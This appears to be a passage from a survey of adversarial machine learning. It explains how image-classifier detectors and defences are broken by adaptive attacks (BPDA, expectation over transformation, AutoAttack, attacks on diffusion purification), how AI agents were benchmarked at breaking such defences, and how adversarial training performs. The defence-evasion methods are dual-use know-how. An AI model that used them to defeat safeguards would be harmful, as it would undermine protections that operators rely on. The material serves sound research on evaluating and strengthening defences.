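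The higher LID figures may be partly due to a weak attack. In a further test on ALBEF, where the attack targeted the combined image and text representation, including the detector in the attack raised the AUC from 74% to 90%. An attacker who knows about the detector can still use the attack that ignores it, so knowing about it should never leave the attacker worse off. The two tests used different batch sizes, which may account for part of the rise. The attack also used a fixed weight for the detector's score, which may not have been the best choice.

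Any detector that reads a classifier's internal features also stops working when the operator replaces the classifier. GraphRectify keeps the main part of the old detector and trains small adapters that translate the new classifier's activations for it. Under attacks that also targeted the detector, this gave a higher AUC overall than training a new detector from scratch, although a new one could do about as well when there was very little data. The operator has to keep running the old classifier alongside the new one because its activations guide the translation.

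### Testing a batch instead of an image

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a batch of queries at once because a single image offers little evidence of an attack. It checks whether the batch as a whole differs from a reference set of clean images, whereas stateful defences search query logs for near-duplicates. The test combines how widely features spread across the batch with how each image's features vary when the defender adds random noise to that image.

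To decide how large a difference is suspicious, the program combines the batch with the reference set, splits the result at random into sets of the original sizes, and measures the difference between them. It repeats this many times and raises an alarm if the real difference exceeds 95% of the random ones. If the batch is clean and comes from the same source as the reference set, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, and this guarantee requires no assumption about the attack. A harmless change in what people upload can still trigger an alarm.

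On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 4/255, the test detected every batch of ten adversarial images when the attack did not take the test into account, and 82% of batches when the attack was adaptive, meaning that it was also designed to evade the test. With batches of 20, the detection rate under adaptive attack was 99.8%. A larger batch makes up for weaker evidence in each image, an advantage that tests of single images lack. For batches of ten, the adaptive attack reduced the detection rate of the spread measure alone from 100% to 19%, and that of the noise measure alone from 49% to 39%.

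An attacker can also hide adversarial images among clean ones. In batches of 50, the test detected an attack that was not adapted to it 90% of the time when 60% of the images were clean, and 35% of the time when 80% were. Zhou and colleagues report results for the adaptive attack only on batches without clean images, so they give no detection rate for the two tactics combined, which could well be more effective than either alone. The test also does not identify which images in a batch are adversarial. The method suits a service that expects a burst of attacks and can switch on a slower check when one begins.

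### How many alarms are real

Detection research usually tests on equal or similar numbers of clean and adversarial images. Few services receive anything like that share of attacks. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is adversarial, and that the operator uses the verifier at a false positive rate of 5%, where it detects 39% of attacks on CIFAR-10. For every 10,000 inputs, the expected numbers are

$$\text{real alarms} = 1 \times 0.39 = 0.39, \qquad \text{false alarms} = 9{,}999 \times 0.05 \approx 500$$

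At a false positive rate of 5%, the verifier detects 39% of attacks, and only about one alarm in 1,280 is real. Even a detector that caught every attack at that false positive rate would raise this only to about one in 500. With a stricter threshold that lowers the false positive rate to 1%, the verifier detects 22% of attacks and about one alarm in 470 is real. For half of the alarms to be real at the 39% detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 4 in 100,000, more than a thousand times lower than 5%.

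Testing in batches does not avoid the problem when attacks are rare and scattered. The same 10,000 inputs make 200 batches of 50, and up to ten of those batches would raise a false alarm. The one batch that contains an attack would be 98% clean, so the test could hardly distinguish it from an entirely clean batch.

More of the verifier's alarms are real when attacks are common. If half of the inputs are adversarial, as they might be on an account that someone is using to probe the system, almost nine in ten alarms are real. A detector of this quality may therefore be useful for examining an account already under suspicion, but not for screening all traffic.

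Some of the false alarms may also be deliberate. In the joined function G, "adversarial" is one more class, so an attacker can target it like any other. The attacker could start from a harmless picture and use the same search to look for a small change that makes the detector reject it while the classifier still labels it correctly. The person who uploads that picture then has to convince the operator that it is harmless, even though the detection is in a sense correct, because someone has tampered with the picture.

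## How defences are tested and why many fail

Most of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017 had looked reliable because their designers had tested them only against attacks not built to evade them. Defences that try to label altered images correctly, instead of rejecting them, have often failed in the same way. Readers cannot tell from a high robust accuracy alone whether the defence was strong or the attack was weak.

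### What a failed attack proves

A classifier f is robust on an image x_i with label y_i only if it gives that label to every permitted version of the image. Over n test images, its true robust accuracy is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|x'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=y_i\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Nobody can check every permitted version, so testers run an attack and count the images it fails to change. The attack tries only some of the versions. Apart from chance variation, the measured accuracy can therefore be higher than R but not lower, which makes it an upper bound.

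Running more attacks can lower the upper bound on robust accuracy if the testers combine the results image by image. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on 40 of 100 images and another on 30, with 10 images in both groups. Robust accuracy is 60% under the first attack and 70% under the second, but only 40% of the images survive both. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommend this way of counting in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They also note that a defender has to show that no attack can work, since an attacker needs only one that does.

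Every designer is asked to try an adaptive attack on the finished defence. If the designer then changes the defence, the attack has to change too.

### Gradients that lead nowhere

A gradient attack can fail even when adversarial examples are plentiful, because the gradient does not lead to them. Athalye and colleagues call this problem obfuscated gradients when the defence's design causes it, and they distinguish three forms.

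Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step with no useful slope. For example, the earlier logistic classifier has weights (2, −1, 3) and a bias of −0.9. If the defender rounds every input value to the nearest tenth before classification, a tiny change to any of the values in the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) has no effect on the score. The gradient is zero, so FGSM has no direction to move in and the classifier looks robust.

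Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets round this. The attacker runs the real defence to compute the output, but when computing the gradient replaces the awkward step g with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If g changes its input only slightly, as rounding does, the simplest replacement is to pretend that it does nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

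In the example, the approximate gradient has the same signs as the gradient without rounding. The attack moves the input to (0.4, 0.6, 0.1), which rounding does not change, and the score drops from 0.2 to −0.4 as before. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack may need more steps.

A defence called thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to about 8/255, and 80% when they also trained the network on attacked images. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce these figures to 0% and 30%. A network trained on attacked images without the encoding kept 47%, so adding the encoding had reduced robustness, probably because the designers' weak attack had produced poor training examples.

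Defences that make random choices produce stochastic gradients, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next. Attackers can overcome this with expectation over transformation, the averaging method used to make the 3D-printed turtle. The designers of one defence, which randomly resized and padded ImageNet pictures, had considered it computationally impossible to attack the full range of random choices. Their strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%, but averaging over random draws reduced it to zero.

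Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a network many times in a row, each time on its previous output. The gradient of the whole chain is a product with one factor per run. Fifty runs that each halve the gradient shrink it by a factor of about 10^15, and fifty that each double it enlarge it by the same factor. An attacker can use BPDA to skip the chain when computing the gradient. The attacker can also search only among images that the chain would leave unchanged, so the chain's gradient isn't needed.

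Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 edition of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers' new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two trained networks on attacked images, and their reported figures held up under testing.

JPEG compression was one of the defences that BPDA defeated in 2018, but researchers still try it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested it as protection for an AI agent that views web-shop pages as images. Accuracy on 60 attacked pages was 40.0% when the attack did not account for the compression and 8.3% when it used BPDA.

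Some test results suggest that a defence obfuscates its gradients. These include a single-step attack outperforming a many-step one, a black-box attack outperforming a white-box one, and random guessing finding adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. Success should also rise with the perturbation budget and reach 100% when there is no limit, since the attacker could then replace the whole picture. Thermometer encoding failed the black-box check, because examples transferred from another network cut its accuracy to 67%, while its designers' white-box attack had left 80%.

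### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that hardly any defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had been tested with adaptive attacks, and still defeated all of them.

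The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are largest, so the output jumps. The designers intended this to make gradients useless, and reported a robust accuracy of 50.0% at 8/255 for a version that was also trained on attacked images. The loss resembles a staircase with uneven steps, and the slope of one step does not predict the height of the next. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the steps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image. After 100 rounds of this, accuracy was 0.16%.

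Another defence combined three networks, four scores and heavy random sampling. It misclassified even unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same picture until it was misclassified. A detector that supposedly caught 71% of attacks caught none once the attack matched the logits of an ordinary picture from another class and accounted for the detector's random noise.

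The successful attacks used existing tools and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. No single method would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### A standard set of attacks

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, automated a more modest test. Their program, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them:

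- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It starts with large steps and halves them when fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss so far has stopped improving. After each halving it goes back to the best image found.
- Auto-PGD with a loss based on ratios of logits, aimed in turn at the nine most likely wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, also for nine wrong classes.
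- Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores, with 5,000 queries.

The basic form of the ratio loss, for an image whose correct class is y, is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{Z_y - \max_{i\neq y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}$$

where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the photograph with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for lorry, it is −2/3. Making all the logits 80 times larger, the trick behind defensive distillation, leaves the ratio at −2/3 and its gradient unaffected.

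Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that do not use randomness. It found a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of them. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 for eight of those. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points. The robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%.

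Each attack in AutoAttack did badly on some model where another did well. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but fell to 0% under Auto-PGD with the ratio loss, so a tester who ran only the first attack would have thought the model highly robust.

AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so two research groups testing the same model should get nearly the same figure, and designers cannot make a defence look stronger by tuning the attack badly. However, AutoAttack is not adapted to any particular defence. It left k-Winners-Take-All with 18.5% accuracy, far below the designers' figure, but Tramèr and colleagues reached 0.16% with an attack adapted to that defence, possibly on a slightly different copy of the model. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, present it as a minimum test.

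Randomised defences are particularly hard to test reliably, even though AutoAttack has a version for them. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) report in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that the public ranking RobustBench, which relies mainly on AutoAttack, excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop when classifying. Adaptive attacks often break such defences, and testing them properly takes a lot of computation.

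### Cleaning the image first

Diffusion purification has both features that make testing hard, randomness and a long chain of computation. It puts a secondary model in front of an ordinary classifier to remove whatever the attacker added. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, called their version DiffPure. It first adds random noise z to the attacked image x_a:

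$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\; x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\; z$$

The defence adds noise to the picture, a diffusion model removes it in many small steps, and the classifier labels the result. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's pattern but leave the subject recognisable, so that the diffusion model, trained on clean pictures, restores only what belongs in a clean picture. The noise must be strong enough to disrupt the attack, but too much can turn the picture into something else. In the main CIFAR-10 test, α, which sets the noise level, was about 0.9, giving the noise a standard deviation of about 0.32. On the −1 to 1 pixel scale that such models use, that is about 41 brightness steps, roughly five times the attacker's limit of 8.

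Nie and colleagues prove that adding more noise makes attacked images, as a group, harder to tell apart from clean ones. This supports the idea behind their defence, but it does not guarantee that any particular image will get the right label at the noise level they chose.

"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" reported that DiffPure had 70.6% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 on 512 test images, with a clean accuracy of 89.0%. The best network of the same design trained on attacked images, without extra data, had 65.2% robust accuracy. DiffPure also did not require retraining the classifier or knowing the attack in advance.

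Nie and colleagues' test was adaptive, but the gradient it used was poor. Computing the exact gradient through every denoising step normally requires storing the results of each step, which took too much memory, so they used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation along the chain of steps. This method is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.

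In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) computed the gradient through a shorter run that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. This run only approximates the defence, but its gradient fits in memory. The table shows their results for different combinations of attack and gradient. For PGD, they averaged the gradients over random draws.

| Test | Attack | Source of the gradient | Accuracy of DiffPure |
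|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | BPDA | Purifier treated as doing nothing | 81.5% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD | Adjoint method | 74.4% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Shorter denoising run | 63.6% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD | Shorter denoising run | 46.8% |

Under PGD, switching to the better gradient lowered DiffPure's accuracy by 27.5 points. With the better gradient, switching from AutoAttack to PGD lowered it by almost 17 points. DiffPure's apparent lead of about 5 points therefore came entirely from how it was tested. At its lowest measured accuracy, it was about 18 points behind the network trained on attacked images.

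BPDA, which was very effective in 2018, was the weakest attack here. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that JPEG compression and blurring barely change an image, whereas a diffusion model substantially changes even clean images. BPDA therefore gets a misleading gradient here when it treats the diffusion model as if it left the image unchanged.

Nie and colleagues' own results showed a possible problem. When they removed the noise without randomness, robust accuracy was only 39.9%. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier. That may be partly true, but randomness also makes the gradient harder to estimate.

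Later tests agree that the first figure was too high but disagree on the correct one. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported 46.9%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reported 56.0% using the exact gradient, which it obtained with less memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. An exact gradient should not weaken an attack, so this result is probably higher than Lee and Kim's because the number of steps and random draws or the defence's settings differed. *ADBM* (2024) judged the earlier tests insufficient and stressed using enough steps and draws. If all three figures are for the same defence, the lowest, Lee and Kim's 46.8%, is the best upper bound, and a better attack could still lower it.

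The computing time needed for a thorough test discourages people from running one. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes two attacks on a diffusion purifier. One reduced accuracy to 69% and the other to about 20%, but the second took two days on two high-end graphics processors for only 64 images.

Testing practice still varies. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) tested a newer purifier with approximate gradients of the kind *ADBM* had criticised. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) used exact gradients, 200 steps and 20 random draws per step. The two papers' robustness figures are not directly comparable, even at the same budget.

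### AI agents that break defences

If every defence needs its own attack, testing takes skilled people a lot of time. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured whether AI agents could do this work. Carlini and Tramèr, who both worked on the paper, had written in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

One search for defences with working code started with 612,495 papers, nearly everything posted to the arXiv preprint server in ten years. Automatic filters cut these to 1,652 that might describe defences against adversarial examples, and manual selection cut those to 211 that clearly did, had public code and differed enough from one another. Most of the code would not run even after hours of work, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. The final collection also included, for comparison, 24 defences that Google had rewritten as clean, simple code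 for a self-study course.

An agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the usual limit on how much each image can change. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. Even a perfect attacker would probably not beat every defence, because a few are networks trained on attacked images, and the better networks of this kind keep more than half of their accuracy when attacked.

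General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, try FGSM, and extend that to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 research defences, respectively. Most of its failures were in getting the code to work, before any attack began. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

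When the agent reached the FGSM stage but its PGD attack failed, this was usually because it did not recognise an obfuscated gradient. Giving it the published paper describing a successful attack on the defence did not help much.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the teaching defences and 21% of the research ones. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching defences but only 13% of the research ones, according to the main text (a figure in the same paper gives 17%). In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the teaching defences and 37% of the research ones.

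Those results date from 2025. The newest model in the public results table, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The main obstacle was working with large, messy codebases, and agents have become far better at this since then, so the scores are best read as a minimum for current agents. In related work on language models, *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI coding agent devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

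The most useful change for defenders is the lower price of attacks. In the 2025 tests, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so designers can have an agent attack a defence before they publish it, and reviewers can do the same. A successful attack shows that the tested code is vulnerable, while a failed one gives only an upper bound on the defence's robustness. Some products may have escaped attack only because nobody thought their defence worth a week of an expert's time, and cheap attacks remove that protection.

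### When success is harder to measure

Breaking an image defence suits automation because a program can check the result by counting wrong labels on images within the budget. In a 2025 position paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to check. The attacker can write almost any text, so there is no natural equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes, and whether an answer is harmful is often a matter of judgement. Rando and colleagues expect worse testing for language models, where even the goal is unclear, because a decade of work on the simpler image problem produced so many faulty tests.

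Adaptive testing can still expose weak defences for language models, since determined attackers have broken defences that looked nearly perfect against fixed sets of attacks. This answers only part of the objection from Rando and colleagues, who are also worried about how anyone would recognise a strong defence.

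## Adversarial training and the robustness it has reached

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from 2018, and only the two that trained networks on attacked images kept their reported robustness. This method, adversarial training, is still the basis of the most robust image classifiers.

### One training step

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make it small on the worst permitted version of each image:

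$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The training program takes a batch of perhaps 1,024 images and runs PGD on each one against the current network. It then updates the weights as usual, but using the attacked images and their correct labels. The next batch needs new attacks because the weights have changed.

The earlier logistic classifier is small enough to train by hand. With weights (2, −1, 3) and a bias of −0.9, it gave the attacked input (0.4, 0.6, 0.1) a probability of only 0.40 of being positive, its correct class, so the error was 0.60. The update adds the learning rate times this error to the bias, and adds the same product times the matching input value to each weight. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weights become (2.12, −0.82, 3.03) and the bias −0.60. The attacked input now scores about +0.06,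 which is above zero, so the classifier labels it correctly. Because the weights have kept their signs, this is still the worst input the attacker can reach, so the classifier is now robust on this example. But the update also raised the scores of negative inputs, which is why training has to go through the whole dataset many times.

The attacks add a lot of computation to training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step with ten PGD steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. PGD also does not necessarily find the change to each image that most increases the loss, so a low training loss does not guarantee robustness.

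### Separate terms for clean and attacked images

Many of the strongest networks use a loss called TRADES, published in 2019, which treats accuracy and stability separately:

$$L\big(f(x),y\big) + \beta\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far an attack can move the network's probabilities, and β sets its weight. Suppose a network assigns a photograph of a cat probabilities of 84% for cat, 11% for dog and 4% for lorry, and an attack changes these to 40%, 55% and 5%. The first term is 0.17, and the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities is about 0.44. With β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used, the second term adds 2.2, so training mostly pushes the network to give both images the same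 answer.

The second term does not depend on the label, so a network that labels the photograph "dog" both before and after the attack is penalized only by the first term. *Auto-ART* (2026) notes that TRADES suffers from gradient masking at some settings, which is again the problem of obfuscated gradients.

### Overfitting and artificial images

Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting. After a while, robust accuracy on the test images starts to fall, although the training loss is still falling and clean accuracy is stable. The network is learning to resist attacks on its training images specifically, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 of them. Stopping early and averaging the weights over training both help.

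Huang and colleagues consider a 2023 recipe the most effective remedy. It adds millions of images made by a diffusion model to the training data. The table shows results they collected for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A WideResNet is a common type of image network, and the numbers in its name give its depth and width.

| Network | Artificial images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.6% | 55.3% |
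| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Only part of the improvement comes from the extra images. The run with 20 million images also lasted six times as long as the run with one million, and the last network is much larger.

The generated images help even though the diffusion model learned from the same 50,000 photographs. One likely reason is that a network cannot memorise images it rarely sees twice. Image quality also matters. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks on images from seven generators and found that better images lowered the loss and made additional images more useful. One of their networks, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7% robust accuracy. Huang and colleagues suspect that quality is not the main factor. They cite earlier work that found generated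 images easier to classify than real ones, and after training on generated images, their own network needed slightly fewer directions in its feature space to classify accurately.

In February 2026, Huang and colleagues added another use for the diffusion model. While it removes noise from a picture, it computes internal features of what the picture shows. Their method feeds the diffusion model a slightly noisy version of the clean picture and trains the classifier to compute similar features from the attacked one:

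$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{AT}} - \lambda\,\cos\big(g(h(\hat{x})),\, d(x_t)\big)$$

L_AT is the usual adversarial training loss, h(x̂) denotes the classifier's features for the attacked image, and d(x_t) denotes the diffusion model's features for the noisy image. A small network g translates between the two sets of features. The diffusion model stays fixed, and the finished classifier runs without it.

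The improvements were small but consistent. With 50 million artificial images, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 94.35% to 95.13% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%. On ImageNet at 4/255, one network's clean accuracy rose from 74.4% to 76.3% and its robust accuracy from 54.3% to 56.4%. Features from a network trained to classify noisy images did not work as substitutes. A CIFAR-10 network reached 62.6% robust accuracy with them and 63.4% without any such features, so learning to generate images seems to produce more useful features than learning to classify noisy ones.

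### The RobustBench rankings

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up public rankings so that researchers could compare such figures. A classifier qualifies only if its gradients are generally nonzero, it always gives the same answer for the same input, and it runs no optimisation while classifying. Its designers must also have published a paper and shared the trained model with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. Designers may temporarily enter results without sharing the model, but the rankings mark these as unverified.

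RobustBench's rules exclude defences that AutoAttack cannot test reliably, including diffusion purification. A warning appears if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks. This happened with k-Winners-Take-All, and rerunning Square Attack from 30 starting points cut its accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%. The site invites researchers to submit stronger attacks, and a separate column gives the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for each model.

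### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks rarely report how accurate an ordinary network would have been. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) made this comparison for all 186 models in four of the rankings. The table shows the average loss in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Ranking | Models | Best model, clean | Best model, robust | Cost against best ordinary network | Cost against same or similar design | Cost against same design only |
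|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Comparing an adversarially trained network with the best ordinary network exaggerates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary network usually also has a better design. Comparing networks with similar designs is fairer, but for 94 models Bunzel had to use a related network because no ordinary version had a published accuracy.

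Some of these substitutes look wrong for CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Bunzel reports that the best model is 20.21 points less accurate than its match, which implies that the match is 95.34% accurate. That is exactly the figure given for the substitute network on CIFAR-10, and a comparable network reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The 14.0-point gap from exact matches is therefore more trustworthy than the 17.5-point gap, although it covers only ten models.

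All four leading models use *MeanSparse*, a method applied after adversarial training. It replaces small variations of a feature around its average with the average, so that an attacker cannot exploit them. On CIFAR-10, this raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network from 73.71% to 75.28% and hardly changed its clean accuracy. Removing small variations can also flatten gradients, as rounding does, so the 1.6-point gain particularly needs testing with adaptive attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the network without MeanSparse first.

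The rankings may be incomplete. Bunzel notes that their newest model dates from 2024, and Ecosyste.ms, which tracks software projects, recorded in August 2025 that their code had last changed in March. Huang and colleagues' best 2026 network scores about three points below the leader in robust accuracy but 1.5 points above it in clean accuracy.

Some researchers judge this balance by a single number. *Robust Alignment* (2026), which presents a training method meant to reduce the conflict between clean and robust accuracy, uses their average. By that measure, an older method with 81.1% clean and 50.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 scores almost the same as another with 81.9% and 49.4%. Bunzel argues against combining the two figures because any single number hides information about the trade-off.

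### How far more computing goes

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness grows with the size of the network and the amount of data. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial images and fitted a formula for the loss, which for perfect artificial data is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays the same. It corresponds to a limit of about 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

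The formula also indicates how to divide a fixed amount of compute between network size and training data. The previous record holder had used too large a network and too few images. With the same compute, a network less than a third as large reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the previous record holder. The new record of 73.71% required more compute and 500 million training samples.

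Progress beyond that looks slow. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching 90% would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. Their largest training run used a little over 10^21 operations, so the estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates across nearly nine powers of ten. It also applies only to this kind of network and training. Better methods could change the estimate, and the researchers recommend looking for them instead of simply scaling up.

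*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* found that, at every model size tested, attackers gained more from extra computing than defenders using adversarial training did. But the trend across sizes suggested that larger models might eventually give defenders the advantage.

### Attacked images that also fool people

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether the predicted ceiling came from a flaw in their formula or in the test. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled these attacked images, and the people were right about 64% of the time on average. Assuming they would label all of the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

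They classed 727 of the images as invalid because at most one of the four labellers gave the original class, and none gave it with high confidence. In 39% of these, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class. A change of 8/255 can evidently turn a small picture of one animal into a plausible picture of another, which is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5% and the estimate for people is 96.5%.

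The two 90% figures may match so closely partly by coincidence. The human participants also mislabelled more than a tenth of the same images before the attack, so the attack does not explain all their errors. They had all worked on the study. The images came from attacks on a robust network, and earlier research had found that such attacks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary networks.

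### What the score leaves out

A robust accuracy figure applies to one budget and one measure of distance. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network trained with 50 million artificial images kept 91.1% accuracy at a budget of 2/255 but 71.3% at 8/255. The rankings do not cover larger budgets, such as the 16/255 used in many attacks on commercial models.

Robustness under one distance measure is also a poor guide to robustness under another. The same network, trained against L-infinity attacks, kept 72.0% accuracy at an L2 distance of 0.5, while the leading network trained against L2 attacks keeps 87.3%. On ImageNet, two networks with nearly equal robust accuracy at 4/255, 54.3% and 54.9%, scored 43.5% and 50.8% at an L2 distance of 2.

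Many real changes to images have no such limit. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models on visible changes such as shifted colours, overlaid geometric patterns, blurring and artistic styles. The models had trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, the attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

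But models trained on more data also tended to be larger. When the researchers separated the two effects, ten times as much data lowered attack success by only 0.46 points, while ten times as many parameters lowered it by 12.5. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and models trained on about 155 times as many images were no more robust. None of these attacks searched for the worst change to a particular image, so the results neither confirm nor contradict the scaling law for adversarial training.

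Training against visible changes generalizes as narrowly as training against small ones. Zimmerli and colleagues trained ResNet50 networks on pictures overlaid with patterns. The networks' robustness extended to new shapes and rotations of the patterns but not to new colours. Under the heaviest pattern tested, six people still identified more than 93% of the pictures, while the best models misclassified about 13%.

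Croce and colleagues found other weaknesses that robust accuracy does not capture. Most robust networks were too unsure of their answers, with an average calibration error (the gap between confidence and actual accuracy) of 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network. Rescaling the outputs removed much of the gap. Adversarial training often made it harder to recognise pictures that belonged to none of the known classes, which matters for false positives. Robustness also varied widely between classes, with deer among the worst protected on CIFAR-10.

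### Whether robust networks categorise as people do

The deceptive images suggest that robust networks and people share some of the same sensitivities. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested how far this similarity extends. They used an image generator to make pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. A search program adjusted the generator's input until, for instance, one classifier labelled the picture "lion" and the other "race car". They made 1,008 pictures using eight classes and pairs of classifiers drawn from a set of four. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

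Each classifier matched people's choices 49% to 51% of the time on pictures made with it, while the majority vote of the other nine people predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be 50%, because the two compared on each picture always gave opposite answers and so exactly one of them matched each person's choice. The experiment could still have shown that one of the four classifiers matched people much more often than the others, but none did.

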